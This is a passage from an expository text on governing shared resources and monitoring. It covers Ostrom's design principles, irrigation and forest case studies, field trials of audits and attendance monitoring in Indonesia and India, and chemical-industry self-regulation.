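People who share a fishery, a forest or an irrigation canal often write their own rules and may live under them for generations, whereas most people in experiments follow a researcher's rules only until the session ends. In the 1980s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University tried to find out which of these self-written rules had worked. Many scholars had assumed that users could not organise themselves and had recommended either government control or private ownership.

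Much of the evidence already existed, but it was scattered among anthropologists, historians, engineers and others who used different terms. The team screened more than 500 case studies and kept the few that described the users, their strategies, the state of the resource and the rules people actually followed. They coded 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. *Institutions and Collective Action in Irrigation Systems* (Tang, 1989) used the irrigation cases to compare systems run by farmers with those run by government agencies.

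Ostrom hoped to identify the specific rules that led to success, but the rules varied too much from place to place. Her team found 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about when, where or how much they could take. The self-organised groups did have broader practices in common. They decided who could use the resource, shared out what it produced, watched one another and punished people who broke the rules. None of them used the permanent retaliation that theorists had proposed for repeated games, perhaps because farmers who abandoned a canal over one theft would lose their own crops too. Some groups never organised, including 11 of the 44 groups of fishers.

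In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) compared lasting institutions with fragile and failed ones, from mountain meadows in Switzerland and Japan to fisheries in Turkey and Canada. She proposed eight "design principles" that the lasting institutions shared. The name is a little misleading, because she did not claim that the resource users had them in mind when they made their rules.

### Sharing water in the Taos Valley

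The acequias of the Taos Valley in New Mexico are communities of farmers who share irrigation ditches, a tradition that Spanish settlers brought to the region. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) describes their rules. When water is plentiful, members receive water and owe work or other contributions in proportion to the land they own. In a drought, the community changes the rule so that everyone has enough to survive.

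The farmers irrigate one section at a time, so they can easily see who is taking water. Suppose 50 farmers share a ditch and one of them keeps his gate open for an extra hour. If the loss were spread over the other 49, each would lose little more than a minute of water, and nobody would have much reason to complain. But if turns begin and end at fixed times, the next farmer loses the whole hour, and he is probably already standing by the ditch. He gains by stopping the theft himself, so the farmers largely avoid the problem of who will pay a watchman.

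Assigning farmers fixed time slots for water works only if the flow is reliable. In Dhabi Minor, a government-run watercourse that Tang and Ostrom describe in *The Governance and Management of Irrigation Systems*, the agency sometimes sent no water during a farmer's slot. Farmers could follow every rule and still get nothing, and they became less willing to cooperate.

Acequia communities have long taken their disputes with each other to outside courts. Agreements that territorial probate courts reached more than a century ago are still the basis for sharing water between communities. Even a largely self-governing commons may thus depend on judges it did not choose and does not pay.

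Other communities hire or elect people to enforce their rules. Tang and Ostrom report that irrigation headmen in Chiangmai, Thailand, paid no tax on some of their land, did no maintenance work and kept some of the fines they imposed, which gave them a reason to catch thieves. In Nabagram, Bangladesh, the farmers employed a water distributor to move the flow from plot to plot, so individual farmers had fewer chances to cheat. In Diaz Ordaz Tramo, a Mexican system, every landholder had to take a one-year turn in office, without pay and with little thanks.

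### The eight principles and their record

Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies relevant to Ostrom's principles and coded 77 individual cases. For each case, they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and whether each principle was present. The table shows how often each principle was present among successes and among failures. The totals differ because many case studies did not cover every principle.

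| Principle | Present in successes | Present in failures |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Boundaries:** it is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| **2. Fit:** rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Users' benefits are in proportion to what they contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| **3. Participation:** most users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
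| **4. Monitoring:** monitors are present and active | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| **5. Graduated sanctions:** penalties depend on how serious the offence is and its context | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| **6. Disputes:** users have quick, cheap ways to settle conflicts | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| **7. Recognition:** government does not challenge users' right to make rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
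| **8. Nesting:** smaller organisations operate within larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

After this test, Cox and colleagues split the first two principles into the parts shown here. They also divided monitoring into watching the users and watching the resource, and required both kinds of monitor to answer to the users. Watching the resource matters because fish stocks can decline even when everybody obeys the quota, if the quota is too high. Of four US oyster fisheries, the two that surveyed their stocks appeared more sustainable.

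The two rows on monitoring are especially relevant to the guardian problem. More than a third of the failures had active monitors, but only one of the nine failures with information about accountability had monitors who answered to the users, and nine is a small sample. The reviewers also relied on the original researchers' accounts and did not code every case twice, so a researcher who favoured community management could have influenced both whether a case was judged a success and which principles were recorded as present. Every principle except nesting had a statistically significant association with success at the 5 per cent level. But the review tested each principle separately, so it can't show how much any of them contributes when the others are in place.

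The 91 studies also received scores from 1 to 5 for their overall support, with 4 meaning moderately supportive. The average was 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, so much of the criticism came from theoretical arguments rather than reports of contrary cases.

### Monitors who share the harvest

Two forests in Nepal suggest why accountability matters. Both had paid guards. In Jylachitti, each household contributed to the guards' wages and the villagers supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards and the villagers had no part in supervising them. People had begun taking too much wood in Dhulikhel but not in Jylachitti. Dhulikhel's municipality had also banned all harvesting, including the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always collected, so the guards were enforcing a rule that many people probably thought unfair.

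A villager who supervises a guard has a selfish reason to do it well, because she needs the wood he protects, but an official may have no such reason. Tang and Ostrom describe Gondalpur, a watercourse in Pakistan. The irrigation department responsible for it received a fixed sum for each kilometre of larger canal. The department's engineer answered to headquarters and managed thousands of hectares. He could do everything his superiors asked while farmers went short of water, and the department's budget would stay the same.

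A guard who is accountable to users can still share the profit with a timber thief, but the two must hide the deal from people who regularly use the forest. The arrangement fails if everyone prefers to share the timber now, just as Hurwicz's circle of guards does.

### Why a first fine can be small

Graduated sanctions look odd under deterrence theory. Suppose a farmer gains 20 each time he takes water out of turn and his neighbours catch him half the time. A fine of 50 would deter him from the start, since he would expect to pay 25 per theft. If the first fine is only 5 and later ones are 50, he will steal until someone catches him, which takes two thefts on average. He then stops, having gained 40 and paid 5, for a profit of 35.

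Communities may accept this loss because many first offences are mistakes, or are committed by families whose crops are dying. Cox and colleagues argue that graduated sanctions hold a community together while still punishing serious offenders. A small fine also shows the offender that someone noticed, and it reassures everybody else. This reassurance matters because, as Tang and Ostrom put it, farmers must be willing to follow the rules "so long as many others are following them". They add that heavy fines can encourage bribery.

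Communities also have to enforce such penalties. In Maharashtra, India, three forest communities had graduated sanctions on paper, but only the successful one applied them strictly. Some critics think close communities hardly need sanctions. Frances Cleaver found that people in Zimbabwe's Nkayi District preferred to spend time reaching consensus about water, and that the village that seemed to cooperate best over water also had many other joint activities. This is a fair objection to treating every principle as a requirement, and it fits the table, where four of the 17 successful cases had no graduated sanctions.

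### Farmers and governments as managers

Comparisons of farmer-run and government-run irrigation often favour the farmers, but the most quoted numbers are unreliable. Ostrom later wrote that 18 of 25 farmer-run systems in Tang's sample had performed well, compared with 40 per cent of the government ones. She also gave the government figure as 7 out of 12, or 58 per cent, which would make the gap much smaller. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson say in *Unequal Irrigators* that the sample contained 29 farmer-run systems, 14 government ones and four of other types. Tang and Ostrom, using Tang's later book, report both good maintenance and good rule-keeping in 6 of the 14 government systems, or 43 per cent, which supports the lower of Ostrom's two figures.

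Eight of those 14 systems had a local farmers' organisation that made and enforced some of the rules, and six of the eight did well on both measures. None of the six systems without a local organisation did. Government engineers ran the main works in all 14, so public ownership alone cannot explain the difference.

Farmers may organise only where they have a good reason to. In the Lam Pra Plerng project in Thailand, a farmers' association failed to attract members in an area where natural flooding already supplied enough water. At Kaset Samakee, in the same project, farmers had no other source of water, and they had to move it quickly through clean ditches because the soil was porous. Most of them kept to the schedule and helped with maintenance. Their need for the project's water may therefore explain both why they organised and why their organisation worked.

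Wai Fung Lam compared well over 100 irrigation systems in Nepal and found that farmer-run systems were in better condition, delivered more water to the far end of the canal and produced more crops than government-run ones. Farmer-run systems tend to be smaller, which could have explained the result, so the researchers added some larger farmer-run systems and some smaller government-run ones. The farmer-run systems still did better in a later set of 229.

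### Forests under guard

The researchers also set up an international programme to measure forests in several countries by the same methods. Legal status mattered less than many conservationists had assumed. Tanya Hayes compared 76 officially protected forests with 87 others and found no statistical difference in how foresters rated the density of the two groups. In a study of 178 groups of forest users, Clark Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom found that more monitoring was associated with denser forest. This held whether or not the users were formally organised, depended heavily on the forest or had strong social ties.

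Chhatre and Agrawal (2008), in *Forest commons and local enforcement*, studied how 152 forests in nine countries had changed over the previous five years. They found that 47 per cent had degraded and 37 per cent had regenerated. They scored local enforcement from 0 to 5 and estimated how it related to each outcome, allowing for forest size, the number of users and what people took from the forest. Among forests that supplied much of their users' firewood, the estimated chance of regeneration was more than 60 per cent with strong enforcement and less than 20 per cent with none.

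Enforcement also worked better where local people did more than obey the rules. At a medium level of enforcement, a forest had a more than 50 per cent chance of regenerating if local people had planted saplings or cleared debris together, and about a 25 per cent chance if they had not. Joint work may make enforcement more effective, or the same public-spirited villages may both work together and enforce the rules.

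The findings on commercial value suggest that enforcement can restrain people even when temptation is strong. Without enforcement, more valuable forests were less likely to regenerate. With strong enforcement, the chance of regeneration first rose with commercial value and fell only for the most valuable forests. But the score measured how *successful* enforcement was. Enforcement is easier where few people want to break the rules, so a high score may partly reflect weak temptation.

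### What the comparisons may have missed

Comparisons between farmer-run and government irrigation systems are biased in favour of the farmer-run ones. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson point out that a community that cannot organise, or that falls into severe conflict, may have no irrigation system left when researchers arrive. A government can keep a bad system running for years. The sample therefore includes failed government systems but only those farmer-run systems that survived.

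Ostrom's supporters can reply that they studied failures as well as successes. Failures make up a large share of the cases in Cox and colleagues' review, and nearly half of Chhatre and Agrawal's forests were deteriorating. The comparison of the 14 government systems also avoids the problem, since agencies kept both kinds going. These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it, because the earliest failures are still missing from the record.

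The condition of a resource can also affect how closely people monitor it. In the Kumaon Himalaya of India, Arun Agrawal and Gautam Yadama found that forests were in better condition where villages had hired guards for more months of the year. In a later study of 95 Indian forests, Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre found the opposite, and concluded that villagers hired guards and imposed more fines when their forests were already in poor condition. This would make monitoring look less useful than it is. If income from healthy forests pays for guards, monitoring would instead look more useful than it is. Researchers later tried to solve this problem by assigning community monitoring at random in six countries.

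### Unequal users

The players in the 1992 experiment on shared resources had equal wealth and power, but farmers who share a canal usually don't. Those near the source get the water first, and richer ones may have other ways to earn a living. Ostrom named group size and such differences between members as the two major theoretical puzzles that remained.

The irrigation evidence mostly suggests that inequality does harm. Tang could estimate how much incomes varied in 27 of his cases. Rule-keeping and maintenance were good in 89 per cent of the systems where incomes varied little, 75 per cent where they varied moderately and 17 per cent where they varied a lot. He warned against relying too much on these figures, because many case studies had no information on income.

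Lam's results from Nepal suggest one way bargaining power affects irrigation systems. Systems with modern headworks, the structures that divert water from a river, performed worse than systems without them, although engineers would expect the opposite. Lam thought the new structures gave farmers near the source more bargaining power. A crude dam needs frequent repair, so upstream farmers have a reason to leave enough water for the downstream neighbours whose labour they need. They have much less reason to do so when the dam is concrete and needs less repair.

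Inequality can also help. The economist Mancur Olson argued that someone who receives a large enough share of a public good will provide it even if nobody else contributes. A landowner with half the fields on a canal may clean the whole canal himself. In northern Pakistan, Asim Khwaja found that the maintenance of local projects got worse as landholding became less equal, but improved again when inequality was very high. But good maintenance under a dominant landowner is little evidence that anyone can restrain him. Cleaver and others have described local elites or officials taking control of assemblies that formally gave every user a voice.

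### Larger groups and wider commons

Studies of group size have had mixed results. Fujita, Hayami and Kikuchi found that irrigators in the Philippines had more trouble organising in larger associations and in places where irrigation was new. In the forests Chhatre and Agrawal studied, the number of users had almost no relation to degradation, and what people needed from the forest mattered more. But larger forests did worse, probably because they are harder to patrol, especially for a small village. Some covered more than 5,000 hectares.

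Ostrom proposed managing large resources by nesting small organisations within larger ones, as many irrigation systems do when each branch of a canal has its own association. Critics such as Oran Young and Fikret Berkes doubt that principles drawn from villages can be scaled up to the whole world. Cox and colleagues say their review can't settle this, because it covered only resources managed by communities. They think it plausible that fair sharing of costs, participation, dispute settlement and nesting would also help at higher levels. But nobody can shut outsiders out of the atmosphere, and a global agreement has no government above it to provide the kind of courts that the acequias used.

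Attempts to copy the principles can reduce cooperation. In Tanrwan, a village in Bihar, India, farmers already repaired their channels twice a year and patrolled for illegal diversions upstream. In 1978 a government agency gave them a formal society with bylaws based on a 42-clause model, and required them to line a canal and adopt a water schedule that did not suit their land. Officials failed to release water on time, and the society's leader later faced accusations of embezzlement that no one could check, because neither side had kept proper records. The farmers ended up cooperating less than before. Imposing participation from outside may violate the principles about local fit and recognition.

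### Users who can walk away

Michael Taylor and Sara Singleton argued that Ostrom's successful communities had something more basic in common than her principles, which was that their members were vulnerable to one another. Several of the principles do seem to presuppose people who need the resource and cannot easily leave it:

- **Accountable monitoring** works because the people who supervise the monitors lose wood or water when the monitors fail. Users with other sources of income have less reason to bother.
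- **Graduated sanctions** require offenders to stay long enough to face the higher penalties. If the water thief can move to a new village with a clean record, he can make another 35 there.
- **Proportional costs and benefits** give members a reason to contribute only if they still want the benefits.
- **Participation in rule-making** produces sensible rules when the people who make them must also live with the results. Users who plan to leave may vote to take everything now.

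Clear boundaries, dispute settlement, official recognition and nesting depend less on this condition, although someone who can leave also has less to fear from a ruling against them.

Most of the field evidence suggests that people cooperate less in managing a shared resource when they can leave or earn a living elsewhere. In southern India, Pranab Bardhan found worse canal maintenance, more rule-breaking and more conflict over water in villages with better links to towns. Fujita and colleagues found that collective action was harder where more households earned their living outside farming. In Mali and Mauritania, absentee owners of large herds took much less interest than small herders in local agreements to prevent overgrazing.

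In an extreme case in Senegal, the local unit of the Mouride, a nationwide agricultural organisation, cleared a forest that farmers and herders had used lightly, and planted groundnuts until the soil was exhausted. The national leadership could then open up new land elsewhere, so it had much less stake in the forest's survival than the farmers and herders did.

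## Randomised field trials of monitoring and auditing

When researchers randomly choose which villages get monitors, the health of a village's forest cannot influence the choice. Random selection also includes communities that would never have organised monitoring on their own, which are usually the ones a government or charity wants to reach.

### Community monitors in six countries

*Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports coordinated trials in 747 communities. The trials covered groundwater in Brazil and Costa Rica, surface water in Chinese cities, and forests in Liberia, Peru and Uganda. In 400 of the communities, the organisers trained local people as monitors, paid them for regular reports, and passed the findings to residents through leaflets, posters or meetings. The other 347 received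 no monitoring programme.

Purohit, in a brief of the same title, reports that in five of the six countries at least 80 per cent of the communities monitored their resource in every quarter of the programme, which lasted about a year. In the six trials combined, people used less of the resource, knew more about it and were more satisfied with it. Purohit calls the effects modest and says they were largest where overuse was worst. The trials used very different measures of use, such as wells' electricity consumption, water pollutants and forest loss, so the combined result is better evidence that monitoring helps than of how much it helps. People's own commitment to protecting the resource rose in Liberia and fell in Peru, with no consistent change overall, so paid monitoring did not generally crowd out good will, though it may have in Peru.

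In Brazil few communities took up monitoring, and even fewer continued. The local partners had less of a presence there, and some communities could not use the equipment. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* (2021) reports that the 80 communities offered the programme were less likely to monitor if their leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate, if the water was physically hard to measure, or if they had other sources of water. The effect of other water sources fits the field evidence that people put less work into a resource they can do without. But all three explanations are tentative, because the researchers looked for them after seeing the low take-up.

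A programme can improve people's behaviour without improving the resource they share. *Cooperation of the commons* (2021) describes a four-year programme, also assigned at random, to help communities in Namibia manage shared rangeland. It led to large and lasting improvements on eight of thirteen measures of social life and behaviour. But it had no effect or a negative effect on the rangeland, cattle productivity and household finances, possibly because the communities could not control grazing.

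### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) compared government audits with monitoring by villagers. Each of 608 villages on Java was about to surface a dirt road with a grant of about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. An elected team in each village bought the materials, hired the workers and accounted for the money at village meetings. Its members could steal by billing for rock that never arrived or for labour that villagers had donated.

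Before construction began, officials in 283 randomly chosen villages learned that the government's audit agency would certainly audit their project and read out its findings at a public meeting. In the other villages, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4 per cent. Olken separately chose about two-thirds of the villages at random for greater participation. His team handed out 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings in each of these villages, and in half of them attached an anonymous comment form. The invitations mattered because Javanese villagers think it rude to attend uninvited, which normally allows the village head to fill the room with his supporters.

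To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road, estimated how much material it contained, and compared the cost of that material with the village's accounts. They also built four short roads to find out how much sand and rock disappears when nobody steals any. On average, 24 per cent of the reported spending was missing.

The promise of an audit reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, or roughly $700 on a typical grant. In additional tables that allow for differences between villages, Olken's estimates for the road itself range from 4.6 to 7.5 points, with standard errors of 3.1 to 4.4 points. A standard error measures how far chance may have shifted an estimate. Researchers usually want an effect to be about twice its standard error, and some of these estimates fall short. Estimates that also include culverts and retaining walls vary less, from 7.7 to 7.9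 points. In the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken judged that the saving more than justified the cost of the audits.

Most of the villages had not yet been audited when the engineers arrived, so officials were mainly responding to the prospect of an audit. Almost 20 per cent of spending was still missing in villages where an audit was certain. Auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom found proof of theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. The chance of a penalty, Becker's *p*, was therefore still far below 1, even though an inspection was certain. Officials may also have switched to another form of corruption, since those in audited villages gave more project jobs to their relatives.

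The invitations raised attendance at meetings by about 40 per cent, but neither they nor the comment forms measurably reduced missing spending overall. The invitations reduced missing wages but not missing materials. A labourer whose pay is stolen loses her own money, whereas stealing $500 worth of rock from a village with 2,500 adults costs each of them an average of 20 cents, so each can leave it to others to complain. The comment forms reduced theft only where schools distributed all of them, because village officials tended to give the forms to their own supporters.

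This finding can be reconciled with the field evidence in favour of monitors who answer to local users, because local people can detect some kinds of misconduct more easily than others. A farmer can see his neighbour taking water out of turn, but hardly anybody in a village can tell how much rock lies under a road.

### Auditors whom the polluters paid

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Originally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and filed a report with the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative.

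The old arrangement had several safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a certificate renewed every two years. They could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify them for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). At that price many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported. The three-year limit did not help much, because an auditor with a reputation for leniency could find other clients. The regulator assumed that the reports were unreliable and did little with them.

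The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits, and it ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010. About half of the plants kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool of money, so that nothing came from the plant.
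- They set a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit whatever the report said.
- They sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings. These back-checks were unannounced and usually took place within a couple of weeks.

In the second year they also tied the fee to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

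Near the end of the trial, the colleges repeated readings at plants under the old arrangement too, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution. The table gives the approximate percentage of readings, across all pollutants, that were within the legal limit.

| | According to the auditors | According to the back-checks |
|---|---|---|
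| **Plant chooses and pays** | 85 | 56 |
| **New arrangement** | 67 | 62 |

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points (standard error 3.9), or about 80 per cent. The old reports were especially suspicious for soot and dust from boilers. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported 73 per cent of plants just under the limit, where a legal reading would not stand out, but back-checks found only 19 per cent there and 59 per cent above the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors still reported 39 per cent of plants just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

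Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 points less often (standard error 2.2) at plants that had not chosen them. Because this comparison is within the same firms, the result cannot be explained by more honest auditors volunteering for the new arrangement. The firms told the truth more often when the rules changed, which directly supports Hume's advice.

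It is less clear which of the changes mattered most. The researchers had too few plants to test them one at a time, and they argue that each change would have done little without the others. An auditor who is paid more but not back-checked can keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. If he is back-checked but nothing else changes, he still wants to please the plant that may hire him again. Assigning him at random does not help if his fee does not cover the laboratory tests. There is some separate evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect, because reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused the jump.

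Money alone may not account for the auditors' honesty. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than inventing them. In the first year there was no stated penalty for inaccuracy, and in the second it could lower an auditor's fee by at most 17,500 rupees. An auditor who cared only about that year's profit would have done better to keep inventing readings. Some probably feared losing their certificate or their place in the scheme, and others may have preferred to do the job properly once they were paid to. The trial cannot separate these motives.

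Accurate reports also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new arrangement was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group (standard error 0.10), mostly because they released less into the water. The standard deviation here measures how much readings vary between plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to 0.14 or 0.11, although the researchers had good reason to believe the readings were real.

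The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, no more than its standard error, because the plants that cut back were the very dirty ones. These plants faced the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases when inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent when readings were less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to cut pollution.

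Plants could also avoid an honest auditor by submitting no report, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for it. Roughly 30 per cent submitted nothing in a given year. Some had shut down or disputed that the rule applied to them, but the researchers suspect that the plants that didn't report included particularly dirty ones.

### Twice as many inspections

Gujarat's regulator also employs its own inspectors, whom the plants do not pay. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance at those plants rose only slightly.

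In a 2014 working paper, Duflo and colleagues report that plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. The trial had therefore gone well by the usual administrative measures, but the regulator was no more likely to discover extreme polluters, those emitting at least about five times the limit.

Inspectors already concentrated on the plants they suspected. Half of all plants received less than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to pollute most could receive ten. The extra visits went to plants of every kind, most of which were not hiding anything that would bring a heavy penalty. Using a model fitted to the results, Duflo and colleagues estimated that visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits, though this figure depends on the model's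 assumptions. The regulator's information about pollution was poor, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would still reduce emissions.

The result was disappointing because most of the extra visits had a low chance of leading to a costly penalty. The visits did take place, so the inspectors had not relaxed, and the result does not show that Tsebelis was right about inspectors and violators cancelling out each other's efforts.

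### Nurses and time clocks

A monitoring scheme can also work at first and then fail. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo, 2008) studied nurses at small government health centres in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, India. A survey in 2002 and 2003 had found these centres closed 56 per cent of the time, usually because the nurse was absent.

In 2006 a local charity, Seva Mandir, began monitoring nurses at randomly chosen centres with locked, password-protected time clocks. On monitored days a nurse had to stamp a register three times. If she missed more than half of those days in a month, she would lose pay for each absence, and if she did so for a second month, she would face suspension. The charity kept the records, but the district's health administration paid the nurses and had to apply the penalties.

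The main test compared 33 centres that had one nurse, whom the charity monitored on Mondays, with 39 similar centres that it did not monitor. Researchers measured attendance through unannounced visits. From May to October 2006, monitored nurses were present on 59 per cent of Mondays, compared with 30 per cent for unmonitored nurses. The estimated effect was 27.9 percentage points, but the standard error was 14.8, and the researchers did not visit the comparison centres until September. From November 2006 to June 2007, the effect was 2.9 points (standard error 10.5). By July 2007, monitored nurses were present on about a quarter of Mondays, less often than unmonitored nurses. At centres with two nurses the effect lasted somewhat longer, but it too had disappeared by the summer of 2007.

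The official registers showed almost no sign of this collapse. Recorded absences did not rise, but nurses claimed more and more "exempt days" for duties elsewhere, and more days on which the clock was broken. Some clocks looked as if they had been thrown at a wall, and nurses openly told the charity that they would break them. A nurse with a broken clock did not have to stamp until she had a working one, and the charity could not replace it if she stayed away from the centre. In September 2007 the charity began requiring nurses to hand in broken clocks and collect them within three days.

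Exempt days were the larger problem, because a nurse could not fake them unless her supervisors went along with it. The increase came from surveys, immunisation rounds and other field work that nobody could verify, while the number of official meetings had not gone up. Officials also began accepting excuses that the head of the district health administration had ruled out. Banerjee and colleagues think that local health officials could not openly refuse a scheme that the head of the district wanted, but were under pressure from the nurses to get rid of it. Accepting the excuses let them satisfy both sides, and almost nobody paid the penalties, although these officially remained in force.

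The public did not object. Most local people had already turned to private healers and doctors, and patient numbers at the centres did not rise when the nurses were there. This is a weakness in Hurwicz's idea that voters can guard the guardians, because voters have little reason to defend a service they no longer use.

### From the report to the penalty

Seva Mandir had already used much the same method in schools that it ran itself. IPA's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India* summarises a trial in 113 informal education centres in the same district, where cameras recorded teachers' attendance and their pay depended on it. Pupils received about 30 per cent more days of instruction. According to Banerjee and colleagues, the scheme halved the teachers' absence rate, which had been 40 per cent. The charity controlled both the records and the pay, so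 nobody else could excuse an absence.

Discretion made Gujarat's inspectors more effective, so J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* goes too far in concluding that incentives quickly fail if supervisors have any discretion over how to apply them. The inspectors used their discretion to choose which plants to inspect, whereas the health officials in Udaipur used theirs to excuse what the monitors had found. An inspector can also use his discretion to avoid plants that bribe him, and the back-checks in the auditor trial guarded against that kind of favour.

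Who pays the monitor matters a great deal, but an independent monitor is not enough. The charity had no reason to protect the nurses, and its records were good enough to show that something was wrong, but they made no difference once officials stopped acting on them. Gujarat's auditors changed what plants did because they did not depend on the plants for work, somebody checked their readings, and the regulator was known to punish the worst offenders. Indonesia's auditors were also independent, but officials there faced little risk of prosecution and had mainly embarrassment to fear.

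The Gujarat arrangement is very unusual. In every other market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires its auditor directly. When the United States tightened its rules on company audits in 2002, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt this. There are also practical objections, such as the long time a financial auditor may need to learn a client's books. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators in such fields might assign auditors for more than a year at a time.

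### Short trials and weak opponents

Banerjee and colleagues would have reported a large success if they had stopped collecting data in October 2006. The community monitoring trials lasted 12 to 15 months, Olken followed each village through the building of one road, and the Gujarat auditor trial covered two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the staff who repeated the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

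The nurses, village officials and factories being monitored were also much weaker than the authority behind the monitors. The factories each had less than about $2 million of capital. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, and in the year before the trial it disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten. The industry went to court to abolish the audits and lost. A company that employs half a city, or that can move to another state, might have won or persuaded the regulator not to act.

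This problem may appear even within the health service. *Deal with the Devil* (2014) describes thumbprint readers that the government of Karnataka, another Indian state, introduced at 140 of its health centres. Nurses, pharmacists and laboratory staff were present 47 per cent of the time at these centres, compared with 40 per cent elsewhere. For doctors the figures were 32 and 31 per cent. Doctors may be harder to replace, which would make a supervisor reluctant to punish them.

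Researchers can run such a trial only where the authorities agree to it. In Gujarat, the researchers also did much of the work of keeping the audits honest. They assigned the auditors, raised the money for the central pool and arranged the back-checks, and they had a reason to do this well because they needed accurate data for their own work. A regulator that adopted the scheme would have to find other people with as good a reason to keep the audits honest.

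## Case records of industries and rival states

Large industries and hostile states can often refuse inspectors or deceive them, so the evidence about them comes from the histories of particular agreements.

### The chemical industry polices itself

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies found that much of the public blamed all of them, so any one company could ruin the reputation they shared. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent.

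In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes its six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities but let each firm decide what results to aim for. A firm had to reduce its waste continually, for example, but it set its own target and could comply by using less office paper. It also assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One board member said the approach had "no iron fist". The association said it would expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

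King and Lenox tested the programme using the reports of toxic releases that American plants must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that estimate.

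Big firms, well-known firms and firms that made little besides chemicals were the most likely to join the programme, which makes sense because they had the most reputation to lose. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but only the non-members' improvement sped up from 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention towards the firms outside it.

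The evidence that members did not improve faster than nonmembers is stronger than the evidence that they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself at other times, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But this comparison depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it is a weak test. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more fully.

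Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached the harsher conclusion that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase amounts to roughly four years of lost progress.

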